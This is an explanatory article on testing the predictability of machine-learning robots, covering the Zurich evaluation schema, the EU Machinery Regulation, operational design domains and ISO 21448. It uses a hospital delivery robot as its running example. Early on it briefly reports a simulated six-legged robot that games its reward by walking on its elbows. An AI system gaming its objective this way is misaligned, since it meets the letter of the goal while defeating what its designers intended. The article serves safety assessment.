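# Predictability of machine-learning-based robots in their intended use: how it is tested and what counts as unpredicted behaviour

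## What does it mean to ask whether a learning robot is predictable?

In robotics, predictability is the degree to which someone can correctly say in advance what a robot will do in given circumstances. Buyers, regulators and safety engineers care about it because robots share physical space with people, and a wrong guess about a robot's next move can lead to an injury. Engineers could predict much of what an older robot would do by reading its program, because people had written the rules it followed. Many newer robots run at least partly on machine learning, which derives its own rules from data or practice. Usually nobody can read those rules afterwards, so anyone who wants to know what such a robot will do has to rely heavily on testing it.

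In 2017 a team led from the University of Zurich made predictability one of the criteria in a schema for rating autonomous robots before purchase. The criterion takes up only a few lines of a table, but it is hard to apply because several of its terms, including "predictable", can mean more than one thing.

### Robots and learned controllers

The International Organization for Standardization defines a robot as a powered mechanism that is programmable in two or more axes, has some autonomy, and moves within its environment to perform intended tasks (summarized in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025). Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its task based on its current state and sensor readings, without a person stepping in. A chatbot is not a robot by this definition because it has no body, and neither is a 3D printer, because it follows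 its instructions whatever happens around it.

A robot works in a loop, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes as "sense-think-act" in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Sensors take in information about the surroundings, control software processes it, and motors carry out an action, which changes what the sensors pick up next. In a learning robot, training produces the part of the control software that turns sensor readings into actions, called a learned controller or policy.

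A hospital might use a robot to carry medicines and linen from the stores to the wards. The robot's laser scanner and cameras measure its surroundings, and a learned navigation controller converts the measurements into a speed and a direction several times a second.

Its maker could have trained that controller by imitation. People first steer the robot through the corridors by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the driver's command at each moment. A training program then adjusts the controller's internal numbers, of which there may be millions, until its commands are close to the drivers' commands for the same readings. The resulting rule fits the situations the drivers met. The controller will also do something in situations they never met, but the recordings contain no direct evidence of what it will do.

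Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The developer writes a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. It might give 100 points for reaching the ward, and subtract 1 for every second on the way and 50 for touching anything. The controller tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The developer defines success but not how to achieve it, which sometimes produces odd results. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot rewarded for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, which reduced the contact to zero. The ICRC compares the process to a drop of water on an unknown mountain. One can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not its route or arrival time. The ICRC also calls the behaviour of such a controller after release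 "entirely unpredictable", which seems too strong, because once training has ended, engineers can run the controller many times and see what it does.

Testers can predict a robot's behaviour with most confidence if its controller is frozen, meaning that its internal numbers no longer change. The controller in use is then the same one they tested. According to the ICRC, most civilian applications stop training before release because learning during use leads to more errors. Some systems do keep learning, and the ICRC's cautionary example is a Microsoft chatbot that soon expressed extremist views. If a robot's controller keeps learning, the trials tested an earlier version than the one in use.

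A frozen controller can still behave unpredictably. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) gives two reasons why. First, the training data may represent some situations poorly, which leaves the controller's output in those situations close to arbitrary. For example, a hospital robot's training data may include thousands of people on foot but hardly anyone on crutches. Second, the controller may overfit, which means it fits its training examples so closely that it fails to generalise to new ones. Some controllers also have an internal memory, so the same view of a corridor can lead to different commands depending on what came before.

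The hospital robot has a frozen controller, and its maker has written down, before any testing, what people may expect of it. These stated bounds are that the robot will keep at least 0.5 m away from people, never exceed 1 m/s (a slow walking pace), and on every trip either arrive or stop and call for help. The maker has sensibly not promised whether the robot will pass a parked trolley on the left or on the right, because a forecast of the exact path would constantly be wrong about details that matter to no one. Bounds can also be too loose. "The robot will stay inside the building" would nearly always be correct, but it would not help a nurse.

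### The Zurich schema

armasuisse Science + Technology, the technology centre of the Swiss defence ministry, funded the Zurich research behind *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2017) by Christen, Burri and colleagues. Agencies that buy robots for rescue work, policing, border control or the armed forces wanted to spot ethical problems before these damaged their reputation or required an expensive assessment, and the research was meant to help them do so. It was also meant to contribute to the international debate on autonomous weapons. The team included ethicists, a lawyer and a US Air Force officer who taught philosophy, and it drew on 21 expert interviews and a two-day workshop. They wrote for the security sector, which does not include hospitals, but nothing in their predictability criterion is specific to that sector.

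In the first of three steps, an evaluator decides whether the machine is an autonomous robot at all. It must be able to sense, compute, act and communicate, at least in a rudimentary way. The evaluator then scores it low, medium or high on five dimensions of autonomy: energy supply, independence from human control, interaction with the environment, learning, and mobility. A single "high" brings the robot within the schema, and five "lows" exclude it. A robot scores low on learning if it cannot learn from past interactions, medium if its makers suspend training and test the result before fielding it, and high if it actively explores and goes on learning in ways that people can explain only with great effort. The hospital robot would score medium on learning. It would still fall within the schema because it works for long stretches without anyone intervening and asks for help when something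 unforeseen happens, which counts as "high" on independence from human control.

In step two the evaluator decides whether the designers intended the robot to harm people or destroy objects. In step three the evaluator rates the robot on 29 criteria common to all robots, plus eight more if it was designed to do such harm. Predictability is one of the common criteria and is grouped with those on behaviour. Christen and colleagues expect these to be harder to determine than the criteria on physical features, particularly when the software can learn.

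Each criterion receives a colour. Green means that the robot fulfils the criterion reliably enough according to the best current testing methods, though better methods may later overturn the result. Amber means either that there is considerable doubt that the robot fulfils the criterion or that there is too much uncertainty for a credible rating. Red means that the robot fails the criterion or fulfils it too unreliably. Grey means that the criterion does not apply, and the evaluator leaves it out of the overall assessment. Each criterion also has a low, medium or high weight, depending on how much it matters for the robot in question.

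The more amber and red ratings a robot receives, the more its buyer has to justify using it. Christen and colleagues set no number of red ratings that rules out a purchase, and they say the schema is "not a decision algorithm".

### The predictability criterion

The core question is whether the system behaves predictably within the "clear and specific circumstances of its intended use". The evaluator is to determine this by "extensive testing", in particular if the system uses machine learning. Predictability is given more weight the more machine learning is involved.

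| Rating | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Green | The robot uses machine learning, but its behaviour "has always been within prediction" and no unpredicted behaviour has ever emerged. |
| Amber | Some rare emergent behaviour occurred in the past. People could explain it well with hindsight, and it had no serious consequences. |
| Red | The behaviour is hard to predict, especially across a broad range of tasks. Past experience makes emergent behaviour likely, and it is hard to explain. |
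| Grey | Predictability is not an issue, because people have programmed the system completely and it involves no machine learning. Christen and colleagues advise caution in using this rating, since the systems are autonomous. |

"Emergent" behaviour here roughly means behaviour that arises from training or from the interaction of a system's parts and that nobody could easily foresee. The colours depend on what the robot has done so far, whether anyone could explain the surprises, and how much damage they did. Mixing these factors causes problems when evaluators rate real robots. More immediately, the criterion doesn't define "predictable", and people easily confuse predictability with four other properties.

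### Reliability, determinism, explainability and safety

Reliability is how often a system fails. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) collects definitions of the terms that a panel of international experts had raised as concerns about autonomous systems. It ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and separates it from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. Suppose the hospital robot cannot get through one particular glass fire door, so it stops there on every trip and calls for help. It is useless for getting linen through that door, but everyone knows exactly what it will do, and it stays within its stated bounds.

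A system can also be reliable while the outcome of using it is unpredictable. The ICRC gives the example of an anti-personnel landmine, which may explode every time something heavy enough presses on it. Its mechanism is well understood, but the person who lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC therefore distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system works, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it. The hospital is mainly concerned with the broad sense.

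A calculation by Araiza-Illan and colleagues shows how much the difference can matter. They compare two systems that estimate a vehicle's position. The first is right 99% of the time but never detects its own errors, so the vehicle drives on false information without warning 1% of the time. The second is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors, so the vehicle drives on false information without warning 0.1% of the time (10% × 1%). However, the vehicle with the second system has to slow down, stop or ask for help during the 9.9% of the time when the system detects an error. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the setting. It probably is for a robot that may stop in a corridor and call a porter, provided porters keep responding.

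A calculation is deterministic if the same input, with the same internal state, always gives the same output. A frozen neural network (the type of software behind most learned controllers) usually works like this. Its behaviour can still be hard to predict, because a robot in use almost never receives exactly the same input twice. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small disturbances in the input to modern machine-learning models may produce chaotic changes in the output. The hospital robot might pass a parked trolley on the left, then brake hard in front of the same trolley when it stands two centimetres further out. Both reactions follow strictly from the sensor readings, even though nobody foresaw the second. The ICRC makes a similar point about software that people have written rule by rule, which can also behave in surprising ways when it is complex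 and its environment changes.

Conversely, a random controller can be quite predictable. If a robot tosses a fair coin to choose the side on which it passes each trolley, no one can predict its next choice. Over 1,000 trolleys, though, the expected number of passes on the left is 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16, so the count will lie between 468 and 532 in roughly 95 of 100 such runs. If there is enough room on both sides, the robot also stays within its bounds whichever side it chooses. Predictability therefore depends largely on whether one is trying to predict a single action, a frequency or a limit. The Zurich criterion does not specify which, and stating bounds is one way to settle it.

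Explainability concerns the reasons for an output. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* treats the lack of it as a separate problem from unpredictability, one that weakens operators' trust and makes failures hard to diagnose. Nurses may notice within a week that the robot always slows down outside the linen cupboard, and may count on it, although no engineer can say why it does so. Or the robot may brake for no visible reason, and an engineer may find in the records that the scanner had registered a reflection in the polished floor as an obstacle. The amber rating covers cases like this one, where the behaviour can be explained but nobody predicted it.

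Predictability is different from safety, which Araiza-Illan and colleagues define as the absence of harm to people, to the environment and certain animals, or to valuable or critical infrastructure. A delivery robot that always drives at 1 m/s and runs over every foot in its way is perfectly predictable but dangerous. Unpredictable behaviour can also be harmless, as with a 200-gram toy robot that wanders about at random. Predictability can still make a robot safer, because people can guard against a danger that they see coming.

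### Predictable to whom?

Whether a robot is predictable depends partly on who is predicting its behaviour. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) took up the subject because governments negotiating over autonomous weapons kept calling for predictability without agreeing on what it was. UNIDIR's press release for its study, *Mystery Machines*, refers to "significant ambiguity" about the term's meaning. In the study itself, *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) gives a simple statement of the idea, which is that an artificially intelligent system should "do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons. The first requirement is predictability, and Holland Michel calls the second understandability. Both refer to people, since someone must have the expectation and someone must be able to understand the reasons.

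*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later digest of UNIDIR's work, states that predictability and understandability are not "static or universally measurable qualities". How far operators can anticipate a system depends on outside factors, including their own capacity to understand it and the environment in which it works. Predictability can still be measured, but a figure for it is incomplete without a record of who was predicting and in what environment. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* makes a similar argument about reliability, recommending asking whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user rather than whether it is reliable in general.

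At least three people have a stake in whether the hospital robot is predictable. The designer knows what the training data contained and how the controller scored in simulation, but may never have seen the ward at visiting time. The nurse who sends the robot on errands knows nothing about its training but a lot about how it usually behaves. A visitor who meets it at a corner knows none of this and may not know where it is going. Araiza-Illan and colleagues consider that last point important because they define a robot as predictable when the plan it chooses, given its goal, matches what the user or observer expects. A robot may therefore be less predictable to an onlooker who doesn't know its goal. This means a maker can improve predictability without changing the controller, for example by having the robot signal where it is about to turn or by teaching the staff what to expect.

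Some predictions need no knowledge of how the robot's software works. Araiza-Illan and colleagues give the example of a heavy autonomous truck, which will be moving in much the same direction at much the same speed a moment from now, whatever its software computes. Physics also limits the hospital robot, since a loaded cart cannot jump sideways. Similarly, a visitor who knows the robot's stated bounds on distance and speed can walk past it without knowing how it chooses its path.

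More predictability is not always better. Araiza-Illan and colleagues warn that people are more likely to abuse a robot in a public place if they know its every move in advance, and conclude that designers should identify the right level of predictability for each group. They report that users in warehouses and factories typically prefer robots that keep to fixed paths and stop for obstacles, even when the robots could plan a way around them. Hospital staff might well prefer this too. A maker who replaces this simple behaviour with a learned controller should get something in return, such as fewer blocked corridors.

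Asking staff whether they find a robot predictable measures how predictable it feels to them, which can differ from how well they can predict it. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) introduces a questionnaire on how far people feel able to predict a system, and compares their answers with how well they predicted it. In an experiment, 200 participants predicted the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. When the program explained its outputs, participants' sense of its predictability changed, but their predictions did not become more accurate. When the researchers made the program more random, participants' predictions became less accurate, but their sense of its predictability did not fall. Participants who felt more able to predict the program did tend to predict it better, but those who trusted it more tended to predict it less well.

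A text classifier is very different from a robot moving towards someone in a corridor, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. Still, the gap between how well people feel they can predict a system and how well they actually can is a good reason to take the Zurich schema's demand for testing literally. A hospital that wants to know how predictable its robot is to the nurses can have them write down what they expect the robot to do in a set of situations, run the situations, and count how often they were right.

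## Where does intended use begin and end, and who decides?

How well the hospital's nurses score on predicting the robot depends on which situations the hospital tests. The Zurich criterion limits the situations to the "clear and specific circumstances" of intended use, but it does not settle who specifies them or in how much detail. In practice the maker usually writes them down first. Product safety law then adds some uses that the maker never intended, and the buyer has to check whether the resulting list matches the building where the robot will work.

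### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

From 20 January 2027, the main law in Europe will be the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older directive. It defines intended use as use in accordance with the information in the instructions for use. The maker writes those instructions and so decides what the intended use is.

The maker's risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that is not intended in the instructions but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". A nurse in a hurry will put a box on top of the hospital robot, and a child will eventually ride on it. The maker has to design for both, even if the manual forbids them. But according to the preamble of the EU Regulation, only conditions that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour can make a machine non-compliant.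 Separately, the maker must guard against foreseeable malicious attacks on the control system.

The Zurich criterion mentions only intended use. An evaluator who read it literally would ignore how the robot behaved during foreseeable misuse, such as when a child climbs on its back. It seems better to include this behaviour but count it separately, because the people in the corridor will encounter the robot during both intended use and misuse.

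The Machinery Regulation does not apply to machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, so it does not cover many of the robots the Zurich team had in mind. An army or police force that wants a similar definition of misuse has to put it in the purchase contract.

### Writing down the hospital robot's domain

A typical description of intended use might be "for the transport of goods in hospitals", which is too vague to test. Engineers of automated vehicles use a more exact description, the operational design domain. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) quotes the ISO definition of this domain as the set of operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, such as weather, place, time of day and road features. A robot taxi's domain might be one city district, at speeds up to 60 km/h, without snow.

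The idea has spread beyond roads. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies it to farm machines, and *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reviews versions for ships. Two distinctions from this literature are useful for the hospital. The first is between a restrictive domain, which excludes any condition it does not list, and a permissive domain, which includes unlisted conditions. The second is between the conditions in which a machine can operate (the operational design domain) and those in which it will have to operate (the target operational domain). The maker knows more about the conditions the machine can handle, and the hospital knows more about those it will face.

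Asking what each requirement is for helps identify which conditions to list. Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory demonstrates this in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019), using the rule that an aircraft's thrust reversers should be available only on the ground. A simple design puts a weight switch on each main undercarriage leg. The rule also has to hold when a switch breaks, so the designer adds a check that a wheel is turning. The design must also handle crosswinds, when the aircraft may land on one leg, and rain, when the wheels may slide over the runway without turning. Ashmore recommends asking how the training data represent each such case and how the tests deal with it.

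The hospital robot's promise to keep 0.5 m away from people produces cases in the same way. It has to hold on a freshly mopped floor, where the robot needs longer to brake, and for a patient whose feet stick out of a wheelchair. A restrictive domain for the robot might look like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Examples of what is outside | Who or what notices |
|---|---|---|---|
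| Floors | Dry vinyl on four storeys, slopes up to 3% | Wet floors, carpet, loose cables | Cleaners, who close the corridor on the robot's map |
| Lighting | From 50 lux (a corridor dimmed for the night) to daylight | Power cuts, low sun shining into the cameras | Light sensor and cameras |
| Crowding | Up to six people within 5 m | Visiting-hour crowds, evacuations | Laser scanner, fire alarm signal |
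| People | Adults and children on foot, in wheelchairs, on crutches or with walking frames | Anyone lying or crawling on the floor | Cameras, which may miss them |
| Lifts | Two service lifts, with nobody else inside | Public lifts, any lift carrying a bed | Lift controls, cameras |
| Load | Closed cart of up to 80 kg | Anything that sticks out over the edge | Weight sensor for the mass, staff for the rest |

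The last column is easy to forget, but a boundary does little good if nobody notices when the robot crosses it. Wet and dry floors produce similar readings on a laser scanner. If the cleaners forget to close the corridor one day in twenty, the robot will regularly work outside its domain while everyone assumes it is inside.

The table's line about people doesn't have room for enough detail, so the maker should also state that a walking frame counts as part of the person holding it. A scanner mounted 20 cm above the floor detects the frame as a few thin tubes, with the person's legs up to half a metre behind the front ones. If the controller measures the 0.5 m from the legs, the robot can touch the frame and still be within its stated bounds.

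Even a short list of conditions allows many situations. If testers distinguish three kinds of floor, three levels of light, four of crowding, five groups of people and three situations at the lifts, they already have 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 540 combinations, before counting the different ways people can move. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and instead requires the test cases to cover all the essential ones. Which situations are essential is still a matter of judgement, as is how testers sample trials from the rest.

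### Harm without a fault

Safety engineers have traditionally worried most about faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, concerns harm that occurs even though every component works as its designers intended. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", and it covers design shortcomings and foreseeable misuse.

Suppose a patient sits in the corridor with one leg in a plaster cast, resting on a stool 40 cm high. The robot's scanner sweeps at 20 cm and correctly measures the legs of the stool. The cameras send sharp images, but the training data contained hardly any human legs in this position, so the controller treats the cast as background. The robot steers around the stool and hits the patient's foot, although none of its parts is faulty.

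ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A parked trolley, which the robot passes as it did in testing | The leg on the stool, after an engineer has identified the problem |
| **Unknown** | A balloon in the corridor, for which the robot slows down although nobody expected it to | The leg on the stool, before anyone has thought of it |

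Developers search for unknown scenarios through analysis and testing. They then change the design or restrict the use until the known hazardous scenarios no longer pose an unreasonable risk. Finally, they have to argue that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. They cannot count these, so much of the argument is based on how rarely further testing finds anything new.

The rows of this table mainly concern predictability, and the columns safety. Once the engineers know about the leg on the stool, they can predict the collision, which makes the robot more predictable but no safer. The balloon matters little under ISO 21448 because it harms nobody, but the robot could still lose its green rating in the Zurich schema because of it.

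### What the Machinery Regulation requires of learning machines

ISO 21448 was not written for hospital robots, and their makers are free to ignore it. They are not free to ignore the Machinery Regulation, which contains special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must meet three conditions:

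- It must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Where software ensures a safety function, it must be possible to record data on the safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for one year, solely so that the maker can demonstrate compliance if an authority asks.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to keep it safe.

The condition on task and movement space comes closest to the Zurich criterion, because somebody has to define in advance what the robot will do and where. For the hospital robot, this could be delivering closed carts along the corridors on its map. However, the condition only sets outer limits, so a robot that brakes hard in front of a trolley for no visible reason is still within its task and space.

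Other provisions relate to predictability less directly. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards from any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour that is foreseeable at the time of sale. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to its operators, in a comprehensible way, what it is going to do and why. This would help the nurse, who operates the robot. The duty does not cover the visitor at the corner, who knows least about the robot but is not an operator under the Regulation's definition.

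A mobile machine that works without constant human control must stay in an enclosed, protected zone or detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, and sometimes it must do both. A hospital usually can't close off its corridors, so its robot has to rely on detection. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely and must receive an alert when something unforeseen or dangerous happens.

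Machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour also need an assessment by an independent body before sale if they ensure a safety function. The European Union justifies this requirement by the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, which might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. The assessment covers only the learned safety system, not the whole machine. A maker can therefore probably avoid it by using a conventional scanner with hand-written rules to stop the robot in front of people, while the learned controller only chooses the route. That may well be good engineering too, because testers can examine a short stopping rule much more thoroughly than a neural network.

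The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is unclear whether the term covers a frozen controller. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, from the testing company Intertek, suggests that models trained before sale may be covered. The full article by Intertek's Pierrick Balaire, which Cristal Standards (2025) republished, explicitly includes controllers that developers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so it would benefit from this broad reading.

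The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen controller can no longer learn, which is a reason to exempt it. But nobody programmed its functions in the ordinary sense, and it is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as it was before its makers froze it. A broad reading that includes frozen controllers fits the purpose of the rule better, although the word "evolving" favours a narrow one. Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, a cautious maker will assume that the rule applies.

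The European Commission's guidance on the Machinery Regulation was still incomplete in late 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had published four chapters of its guide by November, on subjects such as vibrations and seat belts. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions and were still working on the one about autonomous mobile machines. The Commission's guide will not be binding.

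The Machinery Regulation has changed little since 2023. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists a correction that moved the starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027, a 2024 amendment on emergencies, and an amendment from July 2026. Under the July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of the EU's AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change the starting date or the rules on self-evolving machines. A learning robot that first goes on sale in spring 2027 will therefore have to stay within its defined task and movement space, but the additional AI requirements may not apply to it yet.

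### Narrowing the stated use after each surprise

The maker writes the instructions and can also change them. Suppose the hospital robot has made 10,000 trips and behaved unexpectedly on 12 of them: five times in low sun, four times near walking frames and three times in crowds. The maker then issues a new manual that excludes all three conditions, at least one of which was present on 3,800 of the trips. The robot behaved as predicted on the other 6,200. Under the new manual, its behaviour "has always been within prediction", and an evaluator might rate it green, although its controller has not changed.

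The buyer can detect this by also asking what share of the hospital's actual trips fall within the domain, which in the example has dropped from 100% to 62%. The 6,200 trips are also weak evidence that the robot is predictable in the new domain, because the maker chose the exclusions after seeing where the surprises had occurred. Only new trials would show whether the smaller domain is free of surprises.

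Narrowing the stated use can be legitimate. Restricting a function is a recognised way of reducing risk under ISO 21448, and it is better to exclude wet floors than to let a robot skid on them. How reasonable a restriction is depends on whether anything enforces it and whether the buyer can work within it. "Do not use in low sun" is acceptable if the robot detects the glare and waits, but "Do not use near people with walking frames" is unworkable in a hospital.

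The Machinery Regulation makes it difficult for a maker to narrow the intended use in the cruder ways. Nurses will foreseeably send the robot to wards where patients use walking frames, so the maker must address that use whatever the manual says. The maker must first try to remove a hazard through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. Sales literature must not contradict the health and safety instructions, so a brochure can't show the robot passing a patient with a frame if the instructions exclude such patients. National authorities can also order changes to a machine, or its recall, if it presents a risk despite meeting all the requirements.

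The AI Act raises the same problem, since a provider could escape the stricter rules by describing a system as a mere convenience. The European Union addressed this in the July 2026 amendment, under which systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or automation do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

All of these checks concern danger. If the robot merely stops for no reason and blocks a corridor, no authority is likely to object when the maker excludes that corridor from the domain. The hospital can protect itself by keeping a dated copy of every version of the domain and judging each surprise by the version that applied when it happened.

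### Robots that take spoken orders

So far the maker has at least been able to describe a task. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots do whatever the residents ask, such as making beds, fetching water for pills and running baths. They argue that people must be able to predict a robot's behaviour to use it. In their example, a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Humanoid robots are still rare, but the paper reports that shipments are projected to reach about 82,000 in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

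When a resident who has lost some feeling in her legs orders a "toasty" bath, the robot has to decide how hot to make it, even though its manual may never have mentioned baths. Her request extends the robot's use, so in effect the person giving the orders decides what the robot is for. The concept of foreseeable misuse does not restore the boundary of intended use, because people will predictably ask a talking robot for almost anything, including help out of bed or a neighbour's pills. The maker would therefore have to assess nearly every lawful request.

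Such a robot also fits awkwardly into the Machinery Regulation, under which a machine generally has a "specific application", meaning the well-defined operations its maker designed it for. If "obeying household orders" counted as one, the word "specific" would mean very little. So would the word "defined" in the requirement that a self-evolving machine not exceed its "defined task".

The lack of a fixed task is deliberate. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) survey the large pretrained models that developers hope will run general-purpose robots. They count a model as a robotic foundation model only if it can adapt to varied tasks, settings or robot bodies with little extra engineering. They also describe emergent behaviour, meaning abilities beyond what the designers aimed for, as a characteristic strength of foundation models. The Zurich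 schema, by contrast, gives an amber or red rating for emergent behaviour.

Kube and colleagues assessed 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model made the judgements under conservative rules, and the researchers checked the method against experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in only a few areas. Some models may have scored poorly because their developers never reported on a criterion. The results are therefore better evidence of how little developers have demonstrated than of how little the robots can do, though this distinction matters little to a buyer who needs to predict what a robot will do.

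A humanoid's domain has to include conditions that the hospital cart's could leave out. According to *Humanoid Factors* (2026), the defining operational risk for humanoids is gravity. They use energy to keep their balance even when idle, and their batteries drain while their computers and motors heat up. The cart's maker can commit to having it stop and call for help whenever something goes wrong. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors may fall on the person it was helping, so its maker has to state how it will come to rest, and at what battery level and temperature it can still do so.

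Standards offer limited help. In Europe the relevant ones are harmonised standards, and a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to have met the law. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of around 670 existing standards, and concerns that they only partly cover the new requirements on AI. In August 2026 the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP confirmed in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that harmonised standards on AI in machinery were not yet available. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, but it covers stability, not the range of orders a robot may accept.

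A maker can restrict the robot to a menu of skills and have it refuse everything else, but this still leaves many possible orders. With 20 skills, 200 kinds of object and 30 places, there are 120,000 one-step orders, although many of them make no sense. A more promising approach is to set bounds that hold for every order. For example, the maker could require that the robot never move faster than 0.5 m/s near people, lift more than 5 kg, run water hotter than 40 °C or try to lift a person. Testers can check such bounds without a complete list of tasks. However, the bounds exclude only certain kinds of behaviour, and a robot could keep to all of them while bringing a resident her neighbour's pills.

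## What counts as unpredicted behaviour?

A robot that brings a resident her neighbour's pills has made a dangerous mistake, but whether the mistake counts as unpredicted behaviour depends on what the robot's maker wrote down beforehand. If the maker stated that the robot would mix up medicines on at most one errand in 10,000, a first mix-up in 20,000 errands is consistent with that prediction. If the maker stated that the robot would never mix up medicines, the prediction was wrong. If the maker wrote nothing about medicines, there is no prediction to compare the mistake with.

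A robot's behaviour is unpredicted if it occurs in intended-use circumstances and either falls outside the limits its maker stated or happens more often than the maker stated.

In everyday speech, unpredicted behaviour is whatever surprises somebody. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and notes that it is subjective. The paper also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows about it. When the hospital robot brakes for a reflection in the floor, an engineer may say that scanners always have trouble with polished surfaces, while a nurse says that nobody could have predicted it. Both may be sincere, but a dated prediction written before the event is better evidence than either person's memory.

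Under this definition, a maker who writes no prediction can never be wrong, and could truthfully claim the clean record that earns a green rating in the Zurich schema. An evaluator should instead treat a missing prediction as a lack of evidence and choose amber, the rating Christen and colleagues provide for uncertain cases.

### Writing a prediction that can fail

For the hospital robot, a usable prediction might read as follows:

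- Circumstances: all trips with version 4 of the controller, inside version 3 of the domain.
- Limits: while moving, the robot keeps at least 0.5 m away from people and never exceeds 1 m/s. Every trip ends either in arrival or in a stop and a call for help.
- Rates: the robot calls for help on at most 30 of every 1,000 trips, and brakes hard for no visible reason on at most five.

The words "while moving" are new. Without them, the robot would break its distance limit every time a nurse walked up to unload the cart. Limits are often too strict in this way because whoever writes them thinks about the robot and forgets what people do around it.

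A stated rate can also be too tight. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips a month and calls for help on 20 of them on average. The monthly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. If the maker states "at most 20", the robot will exceed that limit in more than four months out of ten although nothing about it has changed, and the staff will soon stop reading the reports. With "at most 30", it will exceed the limit in roughly one month in 80. It would practically never exceed "at most 200", but it could then call for help eight times as often as it does now and still stay within the limit.

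If buyers count only failed predictions, makers have a reason to prefer the loose figure. It is therefore better for the hospital to decide how wide the bounds may be, based on what it can tolerate. If the porters can answer 30 calls a month, 30 is a sensible limit. If a maker can't commit to that limit, the hospital learns that there may be more calls than its porters can answer.

Sometimes the maker doesn't know what to write. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, argues that designers can often learn exactly how an autonomous robot behaves only by experimenting in the field, because the robot and its interaction with the environment are complex and the environment is not fully known. She gives the example of a team of robots searching a building for victims after a gas leak. The robots can either be slow and communicate over long distances or be faster and communicate over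 short ones. She writes that no existing method can determine which is better before the robots are deployed.

This is a good reason to run pilot trials before making a prediction. The maker can base the limits and rates on the results, then test the prediction in new trials, as it would after narrowing the domain.

### Emergent behaviour

The Zurich schema describes green robots in terms of "unpredicted" behaviour but amber and red ones in terms of "emergent" behaviour, as if the two were the same. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* (2022), Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen uses "emergent" only for behaviour that arises from interactions between the parts of a system, as when thousands of ants build an elaborate underground structure together. He says the question of how to deal with emergent behaviour came up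 in 2020, when evaluators assessed four robotic systems as part of Swiss work on the ethical risks of autonomous machines.

Roboticists also call behaviour emergent when it appears in training without anyone having specifically asked for it, which can happen with just one robot. *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, trained to play badminton against people. It managed up to ten shots in a rally, and after each hit it moved back towards the centre of the court, as human players do. The researchers call this movement emergent. However, they had trained the robot on several shots in a row, which makes a central position useful, so a badminton coach might well have predicted this movement.

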